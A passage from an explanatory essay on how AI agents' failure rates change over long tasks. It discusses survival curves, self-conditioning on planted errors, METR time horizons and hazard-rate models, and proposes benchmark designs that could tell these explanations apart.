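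Models with the same final score can also differ in how well they preserve earlier work. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of tasks with failure reports. V4 repaired about twice the share of failed stages that V4.1 did, but V4.1 kept more of its earlier features working.

An agent that remembers a request can still break the requested feature by accident when it edits another part of the program, so a broken feature doesn't prove that the agent forgot the request. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of unsuccessful runs, the agent either skipped an important check of what the user would do or tested a substitute, such as an internal function when the live program still used the old version. This is stronger evidence of poor checking than of forgotten goals.

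*SpecPath* (2026) comes closer to isolating how well agents remember requirements. It keeps the starting code and the final requirements the same and varies only the sequence of requests that leads to them. If an agent succeeds with one sequence and repeatedly fails with another, the difficulty of the programming alone can't explain the difference.

Code that passes every test may still be getting harder to extend, so *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures how code quality changes as agents repeatedly build on their own work. It notes that agents' code often becomes wordy and repetitive, which tests of current features would not detect.

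## Do failures build up at a steady rate as outputs grow?

The simplest assumption is that every step carries the same risk. If each step fails with probability *p*, whatever happened before, the chance of getting through *n* steps without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% risk per step, 90% of runs survive 10 steps, 37% survive 100 and almost none survive 1,000. The half-life is the number of steps after which half the runs have failed:

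half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Failure rate per step | Half-life in steps | Steps that 90% of runs survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 69 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 |

When failures are rare, halving the failure rate doubles the half-life. Going from 99% to 99.5% reliability per step adds 69 steps to the half-life, but going from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because a gain barely visible on one step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

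### Testing the formula on one curve

NCP-Bench ends a run at the narrator's first confirmed conflict, so its survival curve directly tests the formula. GPT-5.2 completed 20 turns without a confirmed conflict in 42% of the worlds. The twentieth root of 0.42 is 0.958, so a constant failure rate would be about 4.2% per turn. At that rate, 1.3% of runs would reach the 100-turn limit, and the average run would last about 23 turns.

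The measured average was 32.9. If the first 20 turns went as the formula predicts, the runs that survived them must have lasted about 46 more turns on average, which corresponds to a failure rate of only 1.6% per turn.

The number of very long runs also suggests that the failure rate fell as runs went on. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, 21 of the 600 runs reached the limit, and five of those had GPT-4o-mini as the narrator. Most of the other 16 were probably GPT-5.2's, since hardly any runs by the other four models lasted that long. The formula predicts that only one or two of GPT-5.2's runs would reach the limit.

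But the failure rate can fall even if no story gets safer as it goes on. Suppose GPT-5.2 has a constant failure risk of 13.5% per turn in half the worlds and 1.2% in the other half. Then 42% of runs survive 20 turns and the average run lasts 33 turns, both matching the measured values. The overall failure rate starts at 7.4% per turn, drops to 2% after 20 turns and ends up near 1.2%, because runs in the riskier worlds tend to fail sooner.

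The worlds do differ in how much there is to contradict, with 8 to 31 starting facts and 5 to 24 commitments. But the risk could also fall within each run, for example if GPT-5.2 stalls more as the story goes on. With one run per world, we can't tell which explanation is right.

### When one error affects the next

The formula also assumes that a failure has no effect on later steps. This could be wrong in several ways, none of which would show up in a survival curve that stops at the first failure.

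Errors may make further errors more likely. After giving one wrong answer, a model might treat it as fact or continue the pattern of wrong answers.

Agents may also recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 4% of steps and, whenever something is wrong, has a 20% chance per step of fixing it. As runs get longer, the share with no mistakes so far falls toward zero, but the share with no unfixed mistake levels off at about 83% (0.20 / 0.24).

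Finally, most runs may be nearly perfect while a few collapse, like the vending machine agents that never got out of a loop. Imagine 100 runs of 100 steps each, with 100 errors in total, for an average error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs have none. If two runs collapse with 50 errors each, the other 98 have none.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

To test whether errors lead to more errors, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

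Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures only whether the latest update was right, given the model's previous total. If the correct total is 40 but the model has written 45, and the next number is 10, then 55 is a correct update. Turn accuracy therefore doesn't count an old mistake again in every later turn.

In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. At a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The error rate per turn rose as the runs went on.

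The rise could be due to the longer text or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, became less accurate as the share of wrong totals in their history grew, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

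This is strong evidence of cause and effect because the researchers planted the errors. In ordinary runs, a model that has already made mistakes may make more just because the case is harder.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, by contrast, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their history contained only right answers or only wrong ones. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, while asking them to check their own answers solved only part of the problem.

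Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without any reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. These are the results for some reasoning models, with the constant error rate that each would imply:

| Model | Additions in one reply | Implied error rate |
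|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's advantage over Claude 4 Sonnet is only 0.04 percentage points per addition, but with it GPT-5 can complete a task five times as long. These models are from 2025, and the task is unusually forgiving, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Reasoning may also help less in messier work. Even with reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled when it took over the simulated fund from an agent that had drifted.

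### The same step is harder in a longer task

Even with reasoning, the error rate may rise within a run. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The models had to write out every result. Zhao used 100 chains in each experiment and ran each chain eight times at each length.

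If each chain had a constant error rate, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the share of perfect 48-step runs was 50 to 63 percentage points below that prediction. For gpt-oss-20b, tested on 96-step chains, the shortfall was 13 points. Copying earlier wrong answers can't explain these shortfalls because the test concerns only the first wrong answer in each run.

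Zhao also compared the same 24 steps in tasks of different lengths. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when another 24 steps followed. In another experiment, among runs that reached step 19, it failed on steps 19–24 in 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when the task continued to step 48.

The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens on Qwen3-8B. Predicting reliability on a long task by raising reliability on a short one to a higher power is therefore risky, because the individual steps may become less reliable in the longer task.

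A curve that assumes a constant failure rate can fit the overall results even when the rate changes during a run. Mittal (2026, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*) tested nine older models on four tasks, such as tracking account balances and following a hidden chain of links. The constant-rate curve fit best of three types in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after their first error.

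Some of this fall may come from earlier mistakes carrying forward. If one wrong balance makes all the following balances wrong, accuracy falls even when the agent makes new errors at a constant rate. Other results look more like a sudden drop. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of 8-link chains. A constant failure rate per link would imply 76% for 16 links, but the model managed only 13%.

Mittal also predicts success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. No constant per-step reliability gives both success rates. A constant reliability of 0.61 would give 2% at 8 steps, and one high enough to give 42% at 8 steps would give almost zero at 100. Averaging over models and tasks with very different error rates could produce this slow decline, as with the easy and hard worlds in NCP-Bench.

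### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can complete comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

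Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few of them were long enough to show its limits. Several stronger models have come out since. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable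 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) pointed out that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would take to do the task fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve. If the rate is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

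The measured 80% horizons were somewhat shorter than this, at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

The parameter *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during a task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6–0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

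But a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, as Ord's original paper noted in a footnote. Zhao proves that this is possible for METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, which is the range METR measured. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

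Repeated runs of the same task also help show whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an equally demanding two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding once at the two-hour task is harder. In METR's newer data, two successes at a one-hour task were typically about as hard as one success at a 1.6-hour task, which points to a rising rate. None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling rate.

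The evidence for a rising rate is weaker. In the newer data, the main analysis showed a rising rate for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons. When Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, the rise was no longer clear for any of the ten.

All of this also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. The corresponding assumption was false for Zhao's arithmetic chains. METR's data would look the same if long tasks were harder from the start.

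The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. METR's and Hamilton's curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. We therefore can't tell from these data how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

### Twelve hours of work is not twelve hours of consistency

The time a task takes a person depends on its difficulty as well as its number of steps, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can stay consistent for 12 hours. Finding an obscure bug might take an engineer four hours and end with a one-line change. Updating 800 addresses at 18 seconds each also takes four hours, but the main challenge is avoiding mistakes. A model could be much better at one of these tasks than the other.

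*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task as an opponent instead of a series of steps. In the Bradley–Terry model, each of two opponents has a strength, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. If the opponents are an AI model with horizon *h* and a task of length *t*, the AI model's chance of success is *h* / (*h* + *t*), which is METR's curve with β = 1. A long task is then hard in the same way that a strong chess player is hard to beat, even in a short game.

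Difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

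METR's score also depends only on whether the agent succeeds in the end. An agent can contradict itself or break rules and still score well, or score poorly just because it lacks a skill. The same is true of the final balance of a simulated business.

The two quantities can be far apart for stories. A person may need months to write a 100,000-word novel. Models can finish one, but the novels that Wan and Chen tested probably contained dozens of contradictions each.

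### Which records would settle the question?

A benchmark that reports only the share of successful runs can't distinguish between these explanations. The time of each first failure shows whether the overall rate changes, but repeated runs are necessary to find out why. For GPT-5.2 in NCP-Bench, three simple models give these predictions:

| | Constant 4.2% risk | Easy and hard worlds | Risk falls in every world |
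|---|---|---|---|
| One run survives 20 turns | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Average length of a run | 23 turns | 33 turns | 33 turns |
| Two runs of the same world both survive 20 turns | 18% | 31% | 18% |

The measured average rules out the first model but can't be used to tell the other two apart. Running every world a second time would probably distinguish them, because both runs would survive in about 31 of the 100 worlds if the worlds differ in difficulty, and in about 18 if they don't. If the two models each hold in part, the count would fall between those numbers.

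METR's data show that tasks differ a great deal. Zhao cites an analysis in which the model either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

To find out whether errors cause more errors, a test has to continue after the first one. But comparing error rates before and after a mistake isn't enough. If the runs in the example with easy and hard worlds continued after a conflict, those with a conflict in turn 1 would have a 12.5% chance of another in turn 2, and the others would have a 6.9% chance of their first. This gap would exist because runs with an early conflict are more likely to be in hard worlds, not because the first conflict caused the second.

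One solution is to compare runs of the same world. A better one is to insert an error deliberately, as Sinha and colleagues did, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. For example, a benchmark for novels could change one character's eye colour in chapter 5 and count the new contradictions in later chapters, excluding any that only repeat the changed colour.
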